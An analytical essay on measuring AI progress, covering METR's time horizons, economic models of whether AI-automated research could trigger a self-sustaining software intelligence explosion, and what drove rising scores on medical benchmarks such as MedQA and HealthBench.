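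On November 20, METR released an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that call for judgment, and finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse where judgment mattered. When they had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. They also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

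### Whether longer tasks mean more ability

Task length is measured on a ratio scale, so a four-hour task takes twice as long as a two-hour task. The difference matters in practice because employers pay for work by the hour. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) defends the long-run trend by arguing that horizons have grown by several orders of magnitude, so a twofold error in one model's horizon barely changes the slope. This is a good reply to the objection that the doubling is an artefact of noisy data.

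A doubling of the time horizon doesn't necessarily mean a doubling of ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the growth in horizons since GPT-4 was within this easier range.

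A doubled horizon probably doesn't mean doubled ability. The time people need for a task seems to rise steeply with its difficulty, so a moderate gain in ability puts much longer tasks within reach. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had more than twice its measured horizon. If ability were proportional to the horizon, Opus 4.6 would have added more ability than the whole earlier history of computing, since each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it. Hardly anyone who used both models would describe the change that way.

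METR also notes that doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work a company can automate, because a model that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways and take longer to correct. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, which goes well beyond what METR measured.

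### From software tasks to clinical work

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long criticized language models as unreliable, and a 50 percent threshold is an easy target for that criticism. No hospital would use a system that fails half the time without someone checking its work. METR also reports the horizon at 80 percent success, which follows from the same curve:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

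For Opus 4.6 this is about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50 percent horizon. According to METR's note, some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more, especially if errors are costly and hard to spot. Extending the fitted curve for Opus 4.6 to 98 percent gives a horizon of about one minute. That is probably too low, because the curve is too shallow for short tasks, and METR would need far more tasks to measure such high reliability. Even so, the estimate shows that a doctor who needs a right answer nearly every time can take little assurance from a 12-hour horizon.

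Time horizons are shorter at high reliability, but they may grow at a similar rate. METR finds that the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at very similar rates and expects the same at stricter thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is consistent with this. It states that agents can now reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. That is at least a threefold rise, though from a much lower base.

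The horizon depends on the kind of work at least as much as on the reliability required. METR found that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. It estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about 2 minutes. A gap of 40 to 100 times is between five and seven doublings, so a field that lagged this far behind software but improved at the same rate would reach the same horizon two to four years later.

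Results from real work are also weaker than results from METR's suite. In October, OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of the two- to four-hour research tasks, eight months after METR had measured a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. He finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts imply. A few months of data from one company can't overturn a trend of several years. The gap between performance on real work and on METR's suite is more convincing, because METR itself found that models do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of an automatic check.

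Clinical work is messy, and METR's time horizons don't measure it. A clinical version would need to time doctors on the same cases and define success so that a grader could judge it without waiting months to see how the patient fared. Even then, the time a task takes a doctor might be a poor guide to its difficulty. A doctor can recognize a dangerous rash in seconds and spend an hour on an insurance form, so a model that can complete the form would have a longer horizon than one that can only recognize the rash, even though recognizing the rash is the more important skill.

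### The 32-fold claim

Pearl's forecast that AI would become "32 times more powerful" in five years can at least be tested on quantities that have a true zero. The table shows how long each quantity would take to grow 32-fold at the rates given so far.

| Quantity | Growth a year | Time to grow 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI chips, 16-bit | 1.36 times | 11 years |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 8.7 years |
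| Efficiency of training methods, round figure | 3 times | 3.2 years |
| METR's 50% horizon, trend since 2019 | 3.6 times | 2.7 years |
| Training compute of frontier models | 5 times | 2.2 years |
| METR's 50% horizon, doubling every four months | 8 times | 1.7 years |
| Effective compute, round figures | 15 times | 1.3 years |

The horizon is the only row that measures what a finished model can do, and it has already risen that much. In METR's January table it rose 35-fold in 25 months, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 121 minutes for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. The outer limits of the two error intervals give a range of 11-fold to 126-fold, although errors partly cancel when models attempt the same tasks.

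Pearl made the five-year forecast in May 2024, the month GPT-4o came out. METR measured a horizon of about 5 minutes for GPT-4o on the enlarged suite, and 214 minutes for GPT-5 fifteen months later. That is a 34-fold rise, even after taking off 20 percent for the later correction. If "powerful" meant the length of software tasks that a model completes half the time, Pearl was too cautious. But he was writing about the care of patients, which nothing in the table measures.

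Some medical quantities, such as missed cancers and deaths, have a true zero, so a 32-fold improvement in one of them would have a definite meaning. Between the two versions of mammography software described earlier, the share of screen-detected cancers that did not get the highest risk score roughly halved, from 12.9 to 6.5 percent, which counts as a doubling in this sense. The same share hardly changed for interval cancers. A 32-fold reduction in interval cancers in the Swedish trial would have left about one case per 18,000 women, but the trial could not confirm any reduction.

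## Whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself

The times in the 32-fold table assume that every doubling takes as long as the one before. If AI systems take over the research that improves AI, doublings could speed up, but only if the added research effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep progress steady.

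### When doublings get shorter

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, describe this contest with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

Here A is software efficiency and I is research input, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ measures the benefit of more people working at the same time, and it is below 1 if they get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as efficiency rises, and θ sets the overall pace. The returns to research effort, r, equal λ divided by β, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

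Today a company has to hire people and buy chips to increase I. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, imagine instead that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so I grows in proportion to A. With A in place of I, the growth rate is θ × A^(λ − β), and each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. If λ is 1, then β is 1/r and the formula becomes:

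next doubling time / last doubling time = 2^(1/r − 1)

With r = 1.2, the ratio is 0.89, so each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the one before. With r = 0.7, the ratio is 1.35, so each doubling takes 35 percent longer. Both cases in the table start with a doubling time of six months, Eth and Davidson's rough estimate for AI software when human researchers do the work.

| r | Ratio | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten (1,024-fold) |
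|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6 months | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 6 months | 20 months | 7.2 years | 27 years |

In the last row, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. In the first row, the doubling times shrink so fast that an infinite number of them add up to only 55 months. No real program can become infinitely efficient, so the equation must stop working before the 55 months are up.

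The value of λ doesn't change whether a field's feedback sustains itself, but it does change how quickly progress speeds up or slows down. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that r is 1.25 and λ is 0.4. Each doubling then takes 0.95 times as long as the last, so the acceleration would be hard to notice for years. If λ were 1, each doubling would take 0.87 times as long as the last.

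The assumption that research input grows in step with efficiency is also uncertain. Efficiency in Jones's equation usually means the compute needed to train a model, while the number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run one. Eth and Davidson note that if a model can be half the size, running it takes half the compute, but training it takes only a quarter, because a smaller model also needs less text. If all progress were of this kind, doubling training efficiency would increase the number of AI researchers by only about 41 percent. They think other methods, which reduce only the compute needed to run a model, roughly make up the difference. They also expect AI researchers to become more capable, which a count of researchers leaves out.

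### Published estimates of r

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software and for the whole US economy. The last column of the table gives the results of the formula above for their central values.

| Field | r | Uncertainty | Next doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 (90%) | 0.61 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 (90%) | 0.78 |
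| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 (90%) | 0.81 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 (90%) | 0.95 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 1.16 |
| US economy | 0.25 | standard error 0.06, if λ is above 0 | 8 |

Four of the five software estimates of r are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. The best data are for chess, where the central estimate is below 1. The researchers followed Stockfish, a free chess program, from 2013 to 2024. They converted its playing strength into efficiency and measured research input by the number of test games volunteers' computers completed each day. Even with 255 data points, they could not rule out that r is 1 or more.

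For each of the other four kinds of software, they had a single figure for the average rate of improvement and counted the people who had published papers on the subject. One data point can't determine several unknowns, so they started with a very wide range of possible values and kept those that fit. The starting range for r was centred on 1. They warn that the results depend on that choice and on which papers they count.

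A simpler method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input, but this can be badly wrong. For chess it gives 2.4, almost three times the full method's result. That is above the threshold for self-sustaining feedback, while the full method's result is below it.

None of these fields is language modelling. The later papers add less independent evidence than their number suggests, because several reuse earlier estimates. *GATE* takes its 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues. Davidson and Houlden (2025) acknowledge in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that both their paper and Eth and Davidson's draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. On this evidence, r for AI software could be above or below 1.

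### The compute that experiments need

Erdil and colleagues mention another possible error that matters a great deal here. If researchers had increasing computing power for their experiments, some of the progress came from the computers. An estimate of r that counts only people is then too high for a world in which the number of AI researchers grows but the number of chips doesn't.

AI companies use most of their research computing for experiments. According to an Epoch AI estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, only about 10 percent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of models it released. If a company had ten times as many researchers but the same chips, many of the researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

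How much this would slow the loop depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this from how companies responded to changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power. If companies readily use more of whichever gets cheaper, one can replace the other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they both co-wrote, calls those findings inconclusive.

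The same paper suggests that company budgets can give a rough answer. If a company divides its money sensibly, an input that makes up a third of spending will raise total research effort by a third of a percent when it grows by 1 percent. An estimate the paper cites puts researchers' pay at around that share of the cost of training models. Doubling research labour, with the same chips, would then multiply total effort by 2^(1/3), or 1.26, and ten times the labour would multiply it by 2.2.

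If AI labour doubled with every doubling of efficiency and the chips stayed the same, research effort would grow only a third as fast as efficiency. For each doubling to take less time than the last, r would then have to exceed 3, and in the table above only SAT solvers have a central value that high. The estimate of a third is old, and labour's share could change a lot once AI does the research. If labour can't easily replace experiments, extra labour would help even less as it became plentiful.

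Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips could run more and more of them. This answer is good if researchers can keep learning from models of a fixed ability, which take less and less computing power to train, but weaker if they have to test each idea in a full-sized training run. A full-sized run uses all the available computing power however good the algorithms are, so better algorithms produce a better model but no additional experiments. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, nobody outside the companies knows how large the experiments need to be.

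A loop on fixed chips would also miss part of the benefit of scale-dependent improvements, which appears only when training runs grow. The paper gives yearly gains of about 2.5-fold at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. On a logarithmic scale, the second rate is less than half the first. Forethought, which generally expects the loop to accelerate, concedes that halving r like this "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". An r of 1.2 would fall to 0.6, and each doubling would take 1.6 times as long as the last.

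Companies can add to their stock of chips because more capable models attract the money to buy more. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, this loop could in principle sustain an acceleration even if software stopped improving. It is slower than the software loop because companies have to build data centres and raise money. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

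### The data that training needs

The other main objection is that AI companies will run out of good training data. In September 2026, Forethought argued in a detailed reply that a data shortage will slow the loop but won't prevent it from accelerating.

One difficulty it describes comes from new techniques. Today's models understand the transformer well because they were trained on millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that people wrote about it. If an AI system invents a successor, no such material will exist. The system might then be as good as human researchers with the methods covered in its training but worse than them with the ones it invented. It could write its own training material, but that takes time and computing power, and models often learn less from synthetic text than from human text.

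The limits of human expertise are another difficulty. Once the data are as good as the best experts can make them, AI has to produce something better than any existing example. Forethought thinks this is possible because difficult problems are often easier to set and check than to solve.

Forethought thinks both difficulties apply about equally to every later step. If each doubling takes 50 percent longer than it otherwise would, a sequence of 6, 5.3 and 4.8 months becomes 9, 8 and 7.1 months, so the doubling times still get shorter. In Jones's equation, a constant handicap lowers θ but does not change r. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the whole process take more than twice as long.

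The argument depends on the handicap staying constant. If good data became harder to make with each generation, β would rise. With λ at 1 and r at 1.2, a 20 percent rise in β would stop doublings from getting shorter. Forethought offers some evidence against a large effect, since data in several areas have already come close to the level of the best experts without an obvious slowdown. But companies could still pay those experts then, so this evidence doesn't show what happens when AI has nobody better to learn from.

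Forethought also expects AI to learn most other jobs quickly once it has become very good at AI research. It calculates that 1,000 people in a job, recording their screens and wearing head cameras, would supply about 300 years of experience in four months. Doctors could record consultations this way, but the recordings would not show which patients were well a year later. Forethought also notes that organizations may refuse to share data and that laws may delay using customers' data.

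### A calculation with current figures

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, doesn't assume that AI does all the research. It asks how much a better model adds to research effort now. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration has three parts:

return to research × research effort gained per ECI point × ECI points gained per unit of efficiency > 1

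Cunningham and his co-authors set r, the return to research, to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research input had both been growing about threefold a year. A regression of Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores on the logarithm of training compute gives about 6.5 points for each unit of log efficiency, or 2.7-fold improvement. For the feedback to sustain itself, the middle term, which is the proportional gain in research productivity from each additional ECI point, would then have to be greater than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

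The paper compares this with what happened after February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code together with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which the paper considers very likely an overestimate. Even a real fourfold gain would be only 9 percent per point, and reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have taken a 12-fold gain. The paper concludes that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

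The 9 percent is probably too high, because if experiments also limit research, total research effort rises by less than engineers' productivity does. But the threshold is much less certain than the single figure of 15 percent suggests. Cunningham and his co-authors list several estimates of algorithmic progress and use one of them. The table shows the results of using others in the same formula, with research input still growing threefold a year.

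| Efficiency gain a year | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times, small training runs | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times, largest training runs | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times, the paper's choice | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10 times, Ho's best guess | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, a real fourfold productivity gain would be enough. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, amounts to 4 percent per point, which would not be enough. Research input may also be growing much faster than threefold now. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If input is growing faster but progress is the same, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

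The 12-fold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff guessed in October's poll would match the gain needed for a 16-point lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but their newest model is presumably further ahead than that. If both polls were right, though, the gain tripled in half a year. At 15 percent a point, a tripling should take about seven points of progress, so the recent return would be above the threshold if the two models were less than seven points apart. The polls are far too weak to establish this, but they show why an average since early 2025 may be a poor guide to late 2026.

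Two of the paper's authors, Cunningham and Whitfill, call the calibration "very loose" in METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026). They don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Whether progress has already accelerated

The earliest candidate for a break in the trend is April 2024. Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the capability scores of the leading models and let the data choose where the lines met. After that date the scores rose 1.95 times as fast as before, just short of the doubling that the team had decided to count as an acceleration. Their method's false-alarm rate in simulated data averaged 38 percent and ranged from 14 to 54 percent, depending on the noise and the period covered.

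METR's time horizons suggest a similar change in 2024, which makes a false alarm less likely. Reasoning models explain the change better than AI doing research does. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The estimated date of the change is some months before the first of them, but such a method can easily be off by a few months. AI doing research can hardly have caused the change, because the leading model of early 2024 could complete only software tasks that take a person a few minutes, and Claude Code wasn't released until almost a year later.

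The doubling of speed that METR found at Anthropic in November 2026 is better evidence, partly because it comes on top of the earlier doubling. The comparison period began in March 2024, so almost all of it falls after the break. Progress in that period was therefore not slow compared with earlier years, though it may have been slow compared with what reasoning models later made possible.

However, a year like Anthropic's doesn't show that r is above 1, because a loop that can't sustain itself can also produce a single increase in speed. Under Jones's equation, if AI's help suddenly doubles research input, progress speeds up at once, whatever the value of r. The gain then fades as the easier improvements run out, unless input keeps growing faster than before.

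In August 2025, METR asked experts and experienced forecasters how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance and the median forecaster 8 percent. If Anthropic's twofold rise on benchmarks reflects a similar rise in effective compute, a change that most respondents thought unlikely is already well under way. But Naam found slower improvement on OpenAI's internal research tasks, which suggests that progress on benchmarks may not carry over to ordinary research.

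Studies of programmers also suggest that AI is becoming more helpful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a 2025 study by Joel Becker and colleagues in which AI made experienced open-source developers less productive. In METR's survey of May 2026, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The paper describes the upward trend as clear but the size of the gains as hard to interpret. Part of the apparent rise may come from the change in method, because the 2025 study measured productivity while the survey relied on workers' own estimates.

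### More automated work at nearly the same pace

AI can do a large share of the work at an AI company without changing the pace of progress much. One reason is that agents take the easiest gains. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly clears the fruit within its reach, but more time or more robots of the same height won't get the rest.

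METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, to a set standard as quickly as possible. Contestants had made 82 improvements that sped up the training 33-fold. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that METR asked two leading contributors how much work each improvement took and had an AI model estimate it too. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 of labour. Most of that time went into ideas that failed.

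METR then gave six AI models the fast program from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while the returns from people's work declined much more slowly. An agent might therefore make most of the changes to a program while people still find the improvements that sustain progress. The test covers one small model that many people had already optimized, so agents might find more to improve in a company's newer code.

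Another reason is that AI may improve only some of the methods that progress depends on. The paper gives the example of two essential training processes whose computing requirements add together. Suppose each uses half of the total computation. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55, a 1.8-fold gain. Even if that process needed no computation at all, the gain would only be twofold. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to the algorithm rather than the researcher's working day. Some methods also have a ceiling, since code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Progress would therefore speed up only temporarily unless AI learns to improve the other parts too.

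According to one paper's summary of the system cards that companies publish with new models, the models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but often fail at complicated debugging. A study of four attempts to have AI do research on its own found weaknesses both in choosing ideas and in carrying them out.

Even if the acceleration sustained itself, it might be limited to tasks whose results a computer can check. According to the paper, this is more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. AI could then get better at programming and at training its successors every few months, but improve much more slowly at work that has no automatic score, such as taking a patient's history.

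### What would settle the dispute

The most direct test would be for a company to keep its research staff and chips constant and repeatedly measure how much compute its latest methods need to match an older model. If each doubling of efficiency took less time than the last, the loop would be sustaining itself. After a first doubling of six months, the fourth would take about four months if r were 1.2 and about 15 if it were 0.7. Telling 1.2 from 1 would be harder. At 1, doublings would stay at six months, and a single new idea could account for the difference of about two months.

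No company is likely to halt its chip purchases as a test, but Cunningham and his co-authors propose easier methods. Companies could publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and AI agents, so that outsiders could subtract the growth in those inputs from the growth in efficiency. They could also give teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and AI labour and compare the results, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The compute objection, which is the main argument against a self-sustaining loop, would be right if doubling AI labour on the same chips barely helped, and wrong if it helped nearly as much as doubling everything.

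## What raised scores on medical tests

Comparisons that hold some inputs constant can also show why AI scores on medical tests have risen. The longest record of scores is for MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Di Jin and colleagues released it in 2020, and the best system they tried answered 36.7 percent of the English questions correctly. Guessing among four options would score 25 percent on average, and the pass mark of the real exam is roughly 60 percent.

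*Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), Google's paper introducing its medical model Med-PaLM, lists the best results up to that December. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives the best results for 2023. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) covers o1-preview, the early reasoning model in the Harvard study described earlier. The Med-Gemini result comes from Google's own paper, and the GPT-5 result comes from Vals AI, a company that tests models.

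| Result published | System | Accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Best system tried by Jin and colleagues | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| March 2022 | BioLinkBERT | 45.1% | 54.9% |
| October 2022 | DRAGON | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| December 2022 | PubMedGPT | 50.3% | 49.7% |
| December 2022 | Flan-PaLM, the model behind Med-PaLM | 67.6% | 32.4% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4, simple prompt | 81.4% | 18.6% |
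| May 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 | 86.5% | 13.5% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 with Medprompt | 90.2% | 9.8% |
| April 2024 | Med-Gemini | 91.1% | 8.9% |
| November 2024 | o1-preview | about 96% | about 4% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | about 96% | about 4% |

Google got the 67.6 percent score with Flan-PaLM, a general model, though people often credit it to Med-PaLM. Sources also differ on the score for Med-PaLM 2. *Reviewing Clinical Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) gives 85 percent, the figure Google announced two months before its paper reported 86.5 percent.

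From Flan-PaLM to o1-preview, accuracy rose only 1.4-fold, but the error rate fell eightfold in 23 months, halving about every eight months. In the 27 months before that, the error rate had halved only once, and most of that fall came in December 2022. Measured by error rate, MedQA scores improved faster than Pearl's yearly doubling for about two years and then stopped improving.

### Saturation and leaked questions

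A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. The English MedQA test has 1,273 questions. A model with 96 percent accuracy misses about 51 of them, and chance alone could move its score by about one percentage point in either direction.

Some of the remaining errors come from faults in the test. Clinicians who checked the questions for Google's Med-Gemini paper judged 7.4 percent of them, about 94, unfit for use because important information was missing, the official answer was wrong, or more than one answer was defensible. A model that misses only 51 questions must have given the official answer to at least 43 of the unfit ones, so gains above about 93 percent are weak evidence of better medical knowledge.

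Models may also have seen the questions before. Developers train them on much of the public web, where MedQA has been available since 2020. Nori, Lee and colleagues cite an earlier check in which they gave GPT-4 part of a question and compared its continuation with the original. They found no sign of memorization but warn that such a check can't rule it out. GPT-4 did about as well on paywalled licensing questions, which is better evidence that having seen the questions before doesn't explain most of its score.

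To avoid fitting their prompts to the test, they also set aside a fifth of each of nine benchmarks while designing the prompts. GPT-4 then averaged 91.3 percent on the unseen part and 90.6 percent on the rest. This shows that the prompts work on new questions, but it would not reveal whether the test questions had leaked into GPT-4's original training data.

### Larger models

The best evidence that computing power raised scores comes from PaLM, a general language model that Google trained in three sizes. Google trained all three versions on a single pass through the same 780 billion tokens, so their training compute differs only because of their size. The table calculates that compute with the formula given earlier, six operations per weight per token. Each model was given five example questions before answering.

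| Weights | Training compute | PaLM on MedQA | Flan-PaLM on MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 25.7% | 35.4% |
| 62 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 40.9% | 46.1% |
| 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 58.9% | 60.3% |

The smallest PaLM model did no better than guessing, while the largest came close to a passing score. Every tenfold increase in compute added about 18 points, with no change in method and no special medical training. This trend can't continue for long, because about 200 times as much compute as the largest model used would take the score to 100 percent.

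The largest of Google's three models used 68 times as much compute as the smallest. Moore's law would take about 12 years to produce that increase, and compute growing at its recent rate of fivefold a year would take 2.6 years. But Google trained all three models in the same period on the same generation of chips, so none of the 33-point difference in scores came from better chips. It came from using more chips for longer.

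Flan-PaLM is PaLM after further training on a large collection of tasks written as instructions. On MedQA, this training added 9.7 points to the smallest model's score but only 1.4 to the largest's. It helped far more on PubMedQA, where a model reads a research abstract and answers yes, no or maybe. The smallest Flan-PaLM scored 67.6 percent, while the largest PaLM, 68 times its size, scored 55.0 percent. Part of that gain may come from familiarity with the test, since Nori, Lee and colleagues note that Google had fine-tuned Flan-PaLM on parts of these benchmark datasets.

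### Better use of the same model

Flan-PaLM's record score on MedQA also depended on voting. Google had the model answer each question 11 times, writing out its reasoning each time, and took the most common answer. This raised the score from 60.3 to 67.6 percent. Writing out the reasoning once, without a vote, had no effect on the MedQA score, and voting lowered the PubMedQA score from 79.0 to 75.2 percent.

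Taking a majority vote of a model's answers to a question helps when its mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. If each attempt had an independent 60 percent chance of being right, a majority vote of 11 attempts would be right 75 percent of the time, a gain of 15 points. Flan-PaLM gained only about half that much because it often repeated the same mistakes.

Nori, Lee and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, developed Medprompt, a method that leaves GPT-4's weights unchanged. They first had GPT-4 write out its reasoning on MedQA's training questions and discarded every attempt that ended in a wrong answer. For each new question, a program finds the five most similar training questions and puts them in the prompt with GPT-4's reasoning. GPT-4 then answers five times, with the options in a different order each time, and Medprompt uses the most common answer.

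Medprompt raised GPT-4's score from 81.4 to 90.2 percent, eliminating nearly half of its errors. Written reasoning added the most, 3.4 points. Including examples and voting over shuffled answer options each added 2.2 points. The researchers call these gains approximate because they depend on the order in which the parts were added. With 20 examples and 11 votes, the score rose to 90.6 percent.

The gain did not depend on doctors' expertise. GPT-4 scored 83.8 percent with the worked examples that clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2, and 86.9 percent with examples it had written itself. Medprompt also helped about as much outside medicine, adding 7.3 points on average on exams in fields such as law, accounting and electrical engineering, compared with 7.1 points on the medical benchmarks.

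Medprompt, a prompting method, slightly more than doubled the odds of a right answer. Increasing PaLM from 62 billion to 540 billion weights had about the same effect but took nearly nine times the training compute. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it shows that a change in prompting can improve results as much as a far larger training run.

Reasoning models made most of these techniques unnecessary. With a simple prompt, o1-preview did better than GPT-4 with Medprompt, and adding worked examples tended to lower o1-preview's score. Outside multiple-choice tests, o1-preview also often did better than GPT-4 in the Harvard experiments, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026).

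### Medical training

Training on medical text raised small models' scores a great deal. PubMedGPT and GPT-Neo both have 2.7 billion weights, but PubMedGPT was trained only on biomedical abstracts and papers, while GPT-Neo was trained on general text. PubMedGPT scored 50.3 percent on MedQA, and GPT-Neo scored 33.3 percent. PubMedGPT also beat the version of PaLM with 62 billion weights. That comparison is less fair, because developers had fine-tuned the small models on MedQA's training questions, while PaLM got only five examples.

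With larger models, the benefit of medical training mostly disappears. In 2024, Daniel Jeong and colleagues compared medical language models with the general models their developers started from. They gave each model three examples and the prompt that worked best for it. The medical version was better in 12 percent of comparisons and worse in 38 percent, and the rest were statistical ties. They suggest that earlier studies found larger benefits partly because their prompts suited the medical model.

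Medical training can still improve how a model writes to patients. To make Med-PaLM, Google kept Flan-PaLM's weights fixed and trained a short string of numbers to place before every prompt, using 40 example questions and answers from clinicians. Other clinicians then rated answers to 140 questions from the public without knowing the source of each answer.

| Clinicians' judgment of the answers | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
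|---|---|---|---|
| In line with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Some correct recall of medical knowledge | 76.3% | 95.4% | 97.8% |
| Some wrong or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |

The share of answers that left out important information also fell, from 47.2 to 15.1 percent. The model can hardly have learned much medicine from forty examples, so it probably learned to give the fuller answers that doctors prefer. Longer answers can contain more mistakes, which may be why wrong content did not decrease. Only one clinician rated each answer, so small differences in the table mean little.

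### Scores on health conversations

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 as a harder and more realistic test than MedQA. It has 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians wrote criteria for what a good reply to each should include or avoid. A language model checks each reply against the criteria and adds or subtracts points. The tested model's score is the share of the available points it earns.

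The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 32 percent, and o3, released in April 2025, scored 60 percent. The score nearly doubled in eight months, but the share of points missed fell only from 68 to 40 percent. On a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, o3 scored 32 percent, and GPT-5 scored 46 percent in August 2025. OpenAI made both the test and these models, and an OpenAI model grades the answers.

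HealthBench also shows how quickly a given level of performance becomes cheaper. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from April 2025, scored higher than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o at one twenty-fifth of the price. The price fell much faster than the 5- to 10-fold a year that Gundlach and colleagues found on general benchmarks, but this comparison covers only two models from one company. Like their price figures, it doesn't isolate the effect of better methods.

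### Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator

Organizing a model's work can also raise its score. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into interactive exercises. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient and has to ask for everything else. A language model called the gatekeeper has the whole case file, and it answers questions and supplies test results only on request. If the file lacks a result, the gatekeeper invents one that fits the case. Another model grades the final diagnosis, and a program adds up the estimated price of the tests.

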